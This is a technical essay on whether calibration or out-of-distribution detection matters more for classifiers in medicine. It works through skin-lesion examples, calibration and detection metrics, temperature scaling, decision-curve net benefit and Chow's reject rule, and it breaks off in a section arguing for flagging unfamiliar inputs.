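# Whether calibration or out-of-distribution detection matters more for classifiers in safety-critical use

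## What calibration and out-of-distribution detection each measure

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, usually with a probability for each class. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so among the cases that receive probability p, a fraction p turn out to be positive (or correctly labelled). An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. An OOD detector scores each input for unfamiliarity and flags those beyond a threshold, so that a person or a fallback procedure can take over. Calibration and OOD detection matter most in medicine, driving and other uses where a wrong answer causes harm, and researchers disagree about which deserves attention first.

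### An ambiguous mole and an unknown condition

A classifier trained on photographs of melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and nevi (ordinary moles) might be given a photograph of a lesion with an uneven border and mixed colours. Some melanomas look like this and so do some harmless moles, so dermatologists would probably disagree about it. A good output might be a 40% probability of melanoma, meaning that about 40% of lesions that look like this one are melanomas. The classifier might then be given a photograph of a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless warty growth that appeared nowhere in its training photographs. No division of probability between melanoma and nevus is correct here, because the lesion is neither, but the two probabilities must still add up to one.

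Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) ran almost exactly this test in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*. They trained melanoma-versus-nevus classifiers that matched dermatologists on standard measures, then tested them on seborrheic keratoses and actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage). Their representative model was less confident on the keratoses than on nevi, but its confidence on keratoses was statistically indistinguishable from its confidence on melanomas. Low confidence therefore could not distinguish an unknown condition from melanoma. The model also did badly on the classes it had learned. After calibration on validation images, its expected accuracy on a set of teledermatology photographs was 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%.

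A longer list of classes does not remove the problem. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes a public contest in which the training data covered eight skin diagnoses. The test data also included images of other diagnoses, which entrants were supposed to label "not trained". Expert dermatologists correctly categorised 26% of these images, and the algorithms 6%. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of them as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many needless biopsies.

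The technical names for the two situations are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, illustrate them with a classifier for cows and camels: a photograph too blurry to settle which animal it shows raises aleatoric uncertainty, and a photograph of a screwdriver raises epistemic uncertainty. They tie the distinction to a factorisation of the probability of seeing an input x together with a label y:

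$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

Calibration concerns the factor p(y | x), how the labels divide among inputs like this one. OOD detection concerns p(x), how often the training process would produce such an input. More data affects them differently. *MelanomaNet* (2025), which describes a skin-lesion classifier that estimates both kinds of uncertainty, states that more training examples similar to the input reduce epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty persists however many photographs one collects. Adding a thousand pictures each of keratoses and moles to the training data would make the second patient's lesion familiar but leave the first patient's mole about as ambiguous as it was.

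### Measures of calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. Write Ŷ for the class the model predicts, Y for the true class and P̂ for the probability attached to the prediction, its confidence. Calibration is perfect if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

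Nobody can check this directly on a finite sample, because hardly any two cases share exactly the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort the cases into M bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\, \bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

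In an invented example of the arithmetic, a model classifies 100 lesions as melanoma or nevus. Its confidence takes only three values, so each value can serve as a bin.

| Confidence | Lesions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.988 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.088 |
| 0.941 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.141 |
| 0.692 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.092 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.088 + 0.3 × 0.141 + 0.2 × 0.092, or about 0.105, which means the model's confidence is on average about ten percentage points too high.

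Log loss needs no bins. It is the negative log-likelihood of the true labels, the quantity most classifiers are trained to minimise:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Here p_i(y_i) is the probability the model gave to the true label. In the example, a prediction made at confidence 0.988 has a loss of 0.012 if it is correct and 4.4 if it is wrong, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the overall loss, which is 0.549. Confusingly, people in this debate sometimes say "minimising log-likelihood" when they mean minimising the *negative* log-likelihood, which is the same as maximising the likelihood. Taken literally, the phrase would mean making the true labels look as improbable as possible.

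The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities. For two classes, with p_i the probability of melanoma and y_i equal to 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a nevus, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

and the example scores 0.153. Lower is better for all three measures, but they do not measure quite the same thing. Suppose someone keeps the model's 100 predicted classes and replaces every confidence with 0.81, the overall accuracy. The ECE falls to zero, since 81% of the predictions are indeed correct, while the Brier score comes out at 0.154, slightly worse than before, because the new numbers no longer separate easy lesions from hard ones. Log loss and the Brier score reward that separation as well as calibration. In expectation, as Guo and colleagues note, log loss reaches its minimum only when the model recovers the true conditional distribution of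 the labels. The measures can also move in opposite directions on real data. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish classifier for unsafe text, reports a correction that lowered the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068 and slightly raised ECE. A claim that calibration improved therefore means little until one knows the measure.

### Measures of OOD detection

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input x is and compares the score S(x) with a threshold λ. In the notation of *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, the detector flags x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise accepts the classifier's prediction. The simplest score comes from the classifier's own output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the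 probability a classifier gives its top class, and treated a low value as a sign that the input might be misclassified or OOD. Other detectors use the network's internal activations or a separate model of the inputs.

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC requires no choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but somewhat less representative of clinical use. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when the threshold λ is set so that it flags 95% of unfamiliar ones. If a detector that catches 95 of 100 keratoses also flags 30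 of every 100 ordinary lesions, the rate is 30%.

A hospital cannot set its threshold that way because it has no representative sample of conditions it has not seen. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe the common practice, which is to set λ at the 95th percentile of scores on familiar validation inputs. A hospital that does this refers about 5% of ordinary cases by design, but does not know what share of unfamiliar cases it will catch.

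*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways data can depart from the training distribution. Under covariate shift, inputs look different but the known classes still apply, as when a clinic buys a new camera and photographs the same moles. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to no known class, as with the keratosis. Detectors in most benchmarks are meant to flag only semantic shift. A blurry dog is still a dog, to use OpenOOD's example, so the classifier should recognise it. In a hospital, however, images from the new camera may also need flagging if the classifier is less accurate on them.

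Out-of-distribution inputs are near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly do not. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Roy, Ren and colleagues count unseen skin conditions as near-OOD, and pictures of something other than skin, or very poor photographs, as far-OOD. Near-OOD cases are not rare, since the 26 most common conditions made up only about 80% of the cases in their teledermatology data. The rest came from a long tail of rare conditions, 199 of which are in their benchmark.

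The line between near-OOD and far-OOD data varies between studies. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD data as having only semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having covariate shift. OpenOOD sorts its test sets for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by how hard they are for detectors. On that benchmark, near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect partly by construction.

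Both calibration and OOD detection can feed into selective prediction, which means letting the model answer some cases and refer the rest to a person or a fallback. Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases answered}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{errors among cases answered}}{\text{cases answered}}$$

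In the example of 100 lesions, the risk at full coverage is 19%. If the 20 least confident cases go to a dermatologist, coverage falls to 80% and the risk to 11 in 80, just under 14%, because those 20 cases contained 8 of the 19 errors. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, found the same pattern on real skin lesions, where deferring the most uncertain cases removed a disproportionate share of the errors. They tested only familiar kinds of lesion. Selective risk depends on how the confidence score ranks the cases, not on whether the scores are accurate as probabilities.

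### Improving one without the other

The standard repair for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised. A neural network first produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T before that step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

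A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. The engineer leaves the network unchanged and chooses T to minimise log loss on held-out labelled data. Fitting only one parameter leaves little room for overfitting. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that the search is a convex problem with a single best answer as long as the held-out data contain at least one error. They trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

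Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. However, how well it works depends on the labels used to fit it, which matters for the ambiguous mole. If three out of five dermatologists say melanoma, a majority-vote label records only "melanoma" and omits the disagreement. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted on such labels with calibration fitted directly to the spread of opinions. The majority-vote version had a worse Brier score in all nine configurations, by between 0.002 and 0.134.

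Temperature scaling never changes which class comes out on top. In a two-class model it also cannot change how MSP ranks the inputs. If d is the difference between the two logits, then

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|d| / T}}$$

and for any fixed T this grows with |d|. An input with a higher MSP than another before scaling still has a higher one afterwards. Every measure that depends on ranking alone, AUROC included, stays where it was.

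For the 100 lesions, a temperature of exactly 2 minimises the log loss and turns the confidences of 0.988, 0.941 and 0.692 into 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. We then add 100 keratoses on which the model happens to show the same spread of confidence as on the kinds of lesion it was trained on.

| Measure | Before scaling | After scaling (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, known lesions | 0.105 | 0 |
| Log loss, known lesions | 0.549 | 0.447 |
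| Brier score, known lesions | 0.153 | 0.141 |
| AUROC of MSP, errors against correct predictions | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| AUROC of MSP, keratoses against known lesions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model is now perfectly calibrated on the known lesions, but it detects keratoses no better than before. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the same result for a model that labels each pixel of an image with one of two classes. The AUROC of that model's uncertainty score was 0.722 both before and after scaling. Its ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043, so scaling can even worsen calibration, at least in a model that was already close to calibrated.

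With three or more classes the argument weakens, because the MSP after scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. An input with probabilities 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 has a higher MSP than one with 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, but at a temperature of 2 their MSPs become 0.47 and 0.52, so the second input ranks higher. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports selective-prediction results separately for raw and scaled outputs for this reason. In practice the change tends to be small. In the benchmarks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024), temperature scaling changed the AUROC of MSP by no more than one percentage point on three image datasets, for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) ran a larger comparison of uncertainty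 methods on ImageNet in *What classifiers know what they don’t?* and called the effect of calibration "mild at best".

In the reverse case, the hospital leaves the model uncalibrated and puts a separate detector in front of it that flags 95 of the 100 keratoses. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call this arrangement "reject or classify". The system abstains if the unfamiliarity score exceeds the threshold, and otherwise passes on the classifier's probabilities unchanged. Most of the keratoses now reach a dermatologist. But if a mole passes the detector with a confidence of 0.988, that number is still inflated. A doctor who trusts it will expect about one error in 80 such cases, when the true rate is one in ten.

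A score can be badly wrong as a probability and still help detect OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave the noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so MSP separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026) write in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* that calibration and uncertainty estimation "answer related but different questions", and they advise medical imaging researchers to report calibration together with selective risk and OOD tests.

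Advocates of calibration argue that most decisions involve familiar cases, and that people can't weigh the consequences of those decisions without probabilities that match how often the predictions are correct. Advocates of out-of-distribution detection are more concerned with inputs for which every available answer is wrong. They argue that these inputs cause the worst errors, and that adjusting the probabilities of the available answers can't identify them.

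## The case for calibrated probabilities

Clinical-prediction statisticians and decision theorists focus on the decision that a prediction informs. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient weighs the harm of each possible mistake by its probability. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the doctor may choose the more harmful option, even if the model ranks patients correctly.

### From costs to a treatment threshold

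Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm and costs f. Leaving a sick patient untreated is a missed case and costs m. Treatment then has an expected cost of (1 − p)f, and no treatment has an expected cost of pm. Treatment is the better choice if

$$p\,m > (1-p)\,f, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > t = \frac{f}{f+m}$$

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this threshold in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in its original form, t = 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. B corresponds to m here, and H to f.

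If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor should biopsy patients whose risk is above 10%, and implicitly regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

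If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, doctors minimize expected harm by treating patients whose risk is above 10%. Among 1,000 patients who each have a true risk of 15%, about 150 are sick. A calibrated model outputs 15%, so the doctors treat everyone, and the 850 false alarms do 850 units of harm. A second model halves every risk and outputs 7.5%, so the doctors treat no one, and the 150 missed cases do 1,350 units of harm. The two models have the same AUROC because halving every risk doesn't change the order of the patients.

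The loss arises because the threshold lies between the reported risk and the true one. A report of 11% would also have been wrong, but it would have led to the right treatment. When an error crosses the threshold, the extra expected cost per patient is the distance from the true risk to the threshold, multiplied by f + m. Here that is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, or 500 for the whole group. The true risk is then never farther from the threshold than from the reported risk, so the average extra cost cannot exceed the calibration error (measured on the probability of disease, without bins) multiplied by f + m. In the example, this limit is 0.075 × 10 = 0.75 per patient.

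The threshold also depends on the treatment. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it lowered the relative risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%.

Doctors have not used the threshold model widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute this to its thresholds, which often look implausibly different from those that doctors act on. They trace part of the gap to cases in which the disease is defined by the event that the treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the original formula then counts that event twice. Their corrected threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction, with a further weight for how much the patient minds the harm.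 The doctor still has to compare the corrected threshold with a probability, so that probability must be accurate.

### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned this reasoning into a way of scoring models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, counts the sick patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for the healthy ones it selects. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, write it as

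$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor is the odds at the threshold, f/m. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are one ninth, so nine false alarms offset the benefit of correctly treating one sick patient. For the 1,000 patients above, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.15 − 0.85/9, or about 0.056, and treating no one has a net benefit of zero. The difference is equivalent to finding about 56 more sick patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Counting each missed case as 9, the difference is again 500.

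A decision curve plots net benefit for a range of thresholds, because patients and doctors differ in how they weigh the two mistakes. It compares the model with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. If the model does worse than either policy at some threshold, using it there is harmful, since the hospital would do better to ignore it. In the 2008 paper, a model that predicted the results of prostate biopsies in 740 men did better than a biopsy for everyone once the threshold reached about 10%, and better than no biopsies up to a threshold of about 90%. Few men would demand a 50% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so the authors took 10% to 40% as the range that mattered.

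Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated groups of 500,000 patients with known true risks, then distorted those risks without changing the order of the patients. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit, and it made some models harmful. Models that underestimated risk could do worse than treating everyone when the threshold was below the disease rate, and models that overestimated risk could do worse than treating no one when the threshold was above it. Risks that were too close to the average never made a model harmful. Miscalibration did less damage when the model separated sick from healthy patients well, and when the threshold was near the disease rate.

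The same study includes a real case, a model that predicts whether lymph nodes contain only benign tissue after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. Surgeons often remove nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation does not help if the tissue is benign. The model was built on 150 Norwegian patients and gave risks that were too extreme for 315 patients in Indiana. Using it was harmful at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed the harm in both ranges. However, the model was recalibrated and tested on the same Indiana patients, so the benefit of recalibration is probably overstated.

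Two models used in Britain to predict heart disease and stroke over ten years provide a larger example. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a validation on two million patients in which the models had almost equal AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore mean selecting nearly twice as many men for treatment.

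The way engineers train a model can cause miscalibration that is large but easy to fix. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts a heart complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames blood vessels. The complication is rare, so the researchers repeated the affected cases in the training data. The actual number of cases was then only 5.4% of the number the model predicted. Changing one constant brought this ratio to 1.00 and lowered the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. Many developers would miss such an error because they report only AUROC. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* (2026) found that tools for childhood appendicitis rarely come with a decision curve.

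### Why log loss rewards the right probability

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than report the true probability. Suppose the true probability of disease is p and the model reports q. The expected log loss and its slope are

$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss has one minimum, at q = p. For the patients with a 15% risk, the expected loss is 0.423 if the model reports 15% and 0.455 if it reports 7.5%. Accuracy does not reward the correct probability in this way, because with a cut-off of 50% both reports count as the prediction "healthy", which is right for 85% of these patients.

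Log loss also has a direct connection to treatment decisions. Imagine one doctor for every threshold t between 0 and 1, with costs scaled so that a false alarm costs t and a missed case 1 − t. If a sick patient receives a reported risk of q, every doctor whose threshold is above q misses the case. Give each doctor a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) and add up the costs:

$$\int_q^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt = \int_q^1 \frac{dt}{t} = -\log q$$

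This is the log loss for that patient, and the same calculation for a healthy patient gives −log(1 − q). A model with a lower log loss therefore does less harm through its mistakes, averaged over all possible thresholds. The Brier score is a similar average that weights every threshold equally, while log loss puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. This is a strong argument for calibrated probabilities in safety-critical work, because the developer does not need to know in advance how harmful each kind of mistake will be.

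An average over all thresholds can also mislead. If doctors only use thresholds between 5% and 25%, a model might lower its log loss by separating risks of 80% from risks of 95%, which changes no one's treatment. Net benefit at a chosen threshold is also a proper score, but not a strictly proper one, since any reported probability on the correct side of the threshold gets the same score.

### Calibrated predictions that do not help

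A model that gives every patient the average disease rate is calibrated, like the earlier one that reported 0.81 for every lesion, but it cannot help a doctor treat one patient differently from another. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) uses such a model to show why comparing the average prediction with the overall disease rate is not enough.

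What calibration does guarantee, if it holds at every predicted risk and not just on average, is the absence of harm. Van Calster and colleagues prove that a model calibrated in this way never has a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. The reasoning is short. In a group of patients with predicted and actual risk p, treatment adds a net benefit per patient of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

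This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so a doctor who follows the model treats only the groups in which treatment has a net benefit. The constant model only matches the better of the two simple policies, which is the least useful way to meet the guarantee.

Defenders of calibration reply that a forecaster should look for the sharpest predictions that are still calibrated. Sharpness is how far the predictions spread out from the average. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients with an average risk of 15% have a risk of 5% and the other half 25%, and a better model can tell them apart. The doctors now treat only the second half, which leads to 375 false alarms there and 25 missed cases in the first half. With a loss of 1 for each false alarm and 9 for each missed case, the total loss falls from 850 to 600, even though both models are perfectly calibrated. The reply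 is sound, but it implies that calibration is only part of what a doctor needs.

### Errors hidden in subgroups

Calibration on average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model reports a risk of 8% for each of 1,000 patients, of whom 80 have the disease, but the true risk is 2% for the 500 women and 14% for the 500 men. If doctors treat only patients whose reported risk is above 10%, they treat nobody and miss all 80 cases. That threshold implies that a missed case is as harmful as nine unnecessary treatments, so the total harm equals that of 720 unnecessary treatments. Doctors who knew the two risks would treat the men, which would reduce the total to 520. The men suffer all of the extra harm, even though a calibration plot for all 1,000 patients would look perfect.

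*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports an analysis of real data in which calibration was good overall but poor in some cohorts. The poor calibration lowered the net benefit of using a model but made little difference to comparisons between models with similar errors. A developer who only compares two models might therefore miss the problem.

Van Calster and colleagues define strong calibration as predicting the correct risk for every combination of patient characteristics, and they regard it as utopian. In their simulations, four predictors with three possible values each produced 81 kinds of patient. A model of exactly the right form, fitted to 10,000 patients, still made visible errors for individual kinds of patient. The errors almost vanished only with ten million patients. They also argue that pursuing strong calibration encourages researchers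 to build models too complex for their data.

Multicalibration, an idea from theoretical computer science, is a compromise. The developer lists groups that matter, which may overlap, and requires calibration within each:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p}(X) = v,\; X \in g) = v \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and every predicted value } v$$

An algorithm can approximate this by repeatedly finding a group and a prediction level at which the average outcome differs from the prediction, then shifting those predictions to match. Shifting the predictions by d for a share s of the population in this way lowers the average squared error by s × d². Squared error cannot fall below zero, so if the algorithm makes only corrections above some minimum size, it must eventually stop. Because the corrections reduce overall error, fairness to subgroups does not have to make predictions less accurate for the average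 patient.

In practice, the number of available patients limits multicalibration. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it to draw a reliable calibration curve. At a disease rate of 8%, that means about 2,500 patients for each listed group. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) asks developers to supply a calibration plot for each relevant group, but acknowledges that some combinations of groups will be too small to analyse. Multicalibration also protects only the groups that someone has listed and that are recorded in the data.

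Decision calibration relaxes the requirement differently, by requiring probabilities to be correct only on average within each group of patients for whom the model recommends the same action. With one threshold t, the two groups are the patients whose predictions are above t and those whose predictions are below it. If the average prediction in the upper group matches its disease rate, that rate must be above t, so treating the group is better than not treating it. By the same reasoning, if the average prediction in the lower group matches its disease rate, not treating that group is better. Matching the average in both groups is therefore enough to rule out harm at that threshold.

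Checking calibration only for the decisions a user faces saves more work when there are many classes. If a skin classifier reports probabilities for eight diagnoses in steps of one tenth, there are 19,448 possible reports, and nobody could check the observed frequencies for each. A dermatologist who chooses between reassurance, a follow-up visit and a biopsy needs the probabilities to match the observed frequencies in only three groups, one for each choice.

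*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* contains a related theorem about risk scores that rise with the true disease rate. Such a score has the highest net benefit of all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at the treatment threshold, and calibration errors elsewhere do not reduce that benefit. But the guarantee holds only for the thresholds that the developer planned for, so it may not cover a patient who dreads surgery and therefore has a higher threshold than most.

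### Chow's rule

People who want a separate flag for difficult cases get a direct answer from this side of the debate. Referral is just another action with a cost, and calibrated probabilities already determine when it is the cheapest one. The rule comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. If every error costs 1 and a referral costs r, an answer has an expected cost of one minus the top probability. The system should therefore refer the case if

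$$\max_k\, p_k < 1 - r$$

With correct probabilities, no other rule achieves the same error rate as Chow's with fewer referrals. Chow also showed how to work out the error rate from the referrals alone. If a system is calibrated, its expected number of errors is the sum of one minus the top probability over the cases it answers, so a hospital can estimate this number before it knows any of the true diagnoses.

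Calibration reduces the total loss in the earlier example of 100 lesions. Suppose a referral counts as a loss of 0.15 and an error as a loss of 1, so the system should refer any lesion with a top probability below 0.85. After temperature scaling, the model refers the 50 lesions with confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, for a loss of 7.5, and makes 5 errors on the rest, for a total of 12.5. Before scaling, the model's confidence on the 30 lesions in the 0.80 group is 0.941, so it classifies them instead of referring them. It refers only 20 lesions and makes 11 errors, for a total of 14. An engineer could get the same 12.5 from the uncalibrated model by tuning the cut-off on labelled cases, since scaling does not change the ranking, but would have to tune it again whenever the loss assigned to a referral changed.

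If a missed case carries a loss of 9, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.45, then leaving a patient with risk p untreated has an expected loss of 9p, and treating the patient has an expected loss of 1 − p. Referral therefore has the lowest expected loss between two cut-offs, at risks of 5% and 55%. Pauker and Kassirer reached a similar result for diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which recommends that doctors withhold treatment below a lower threshold, treat at once above an upper one, and order the test only in between. Miscalibration also moves these cut-offs. If a model halves every risk, it reports 4% for a patient whose true risk is 8%, and the patient goes home untreated, at an expected loss of 0.72 instead of the 0.45 from referral.

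Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are exactly right and that every input belongs to a known class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals. A separate cut-off for each class did better than the rule on satellite and aerial images. The second assumption fails for a condition outside the known classes, such as the keratosis.

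Even when all the classes are known, Chow's rule also has the difficulty that it penalizes every referral equally, although some referrals are more useful than others. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that someone who has to decide now should take the option with the best expected result, however uncertain the estimate. Uncertainty matters when deciding whether to gather more information. In their example, a traveller choosing between a bus that reaches the station on time in 70% of cases and one that does so in 67% should take the first, even if the difference is far from statistically significant, and might collect more data for the next trip.

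Two patients each have a reported risk of 15%. For the first, no expert could give a better figure. The second has a risk of either 5% or 25%, with equal probability, and a specialist could tell which. If neither can be referred, both should be treated, at an expected loss of 0.85 each. A specialist's opinion would lower the second patient's expected loss to 0.60, by the same arithmetic as for the sharper model. A referral is therefore worth up to 0.25 for the second patient and nothing for the first. The two reported probabilities are identical and may both be perfectly calibrated, so no rule based on them alone can tell the patients apart.

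Some researchers try to answer this by calibrating more than one number. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, adjust a network to output a calibrated distribution over the class probabilities, which can be used to estimate how likely two experts are to disagree. A hospital could use that estimate to avoid referring cases on which specialists are divided. However, the method learns about disagreement from cases that experts have already labelled, so it cannot learn how much they disagree about a condition missing from those cases. Kelly, who calls calibration the foundation of reliability, asks for separate evidence that a model's uncertainty rises on out-of-distribution data.

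## The case for flagging what the model does not know

Chow's rule and the treatment threshold work only if the patient has one of the conditions on the model's list. Many researchers in AI safety and medical machine learning think this is too much to assume. They argue that a classifier's probabilities mean little for inputs unlike its training data, however well calibrated they are on familiar ones, so the system needs a way to withhold its answer. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, warn of a wrong diagnosis made "with such high confidence that the data isn't flagged for human inspection". Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, want medical models to be able to say "I don't know", much as doctors ask a colleague about an unusual case. They point out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way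 to abstain.

In 2019, Edmon Begoli and two co-authors argued more broadly for measures of how far doctors can trust a model's output. In an interview with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Begoli called such certification "a necessary step to avoid misdiagnoses and other potential errors". Calibrated probabilities would presumably count towards it, so the case for a separate flag needs a further argument, which starts from how engineers train classifiers.

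### Log loss where there are no data

Log loss rewards a model for reporting the true probability, but only on average over the inputs that the training process produces. If q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y, the expected log loss is

$$\int p(x) \left[ -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x) \right] dx$$

The bracket is the expected loss at one input x, and p(x) is the weight it receives. Where p(x) is zero, the model's output has no effect on the total loss. Suppose two classifiers give the same probabilities for every melanoma and nevus, but on keratoses one assigns a 50% probability to melanoma and the other 99.9%. They have the same training loss. They also have the same log loss and calibration error on held-out photographs of melanomas and nevi, because those photographs come from the same distribution as the training data.

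Rare inputs have almost as little influence on the average training loss. Suppose one training photograph in 10,000 shows an unusual kind of lesion that is equally likely to be a melanoma or a nevus. A model that reports 99.9% for these lesions has an expected loss of 3.45 on each, compared with 0.69 for a model that reports 50%. Averaged over all the photographs, the difference is less than 0.0003, which a tiny improvement on common moles would offset.

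Log loss also has no correct answer to reward for an input such as the keratosis. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) concludes that training of this kind calibrates a network only on the training distribution, and leaves its uncertainty elsewhere uncontrolled unless engineers also train it on out-of-distribution examples. The network still produces an output for a keratosis, but that output depends on the architecture, the starting weights and how the network happens to extend the patterns it has learned.

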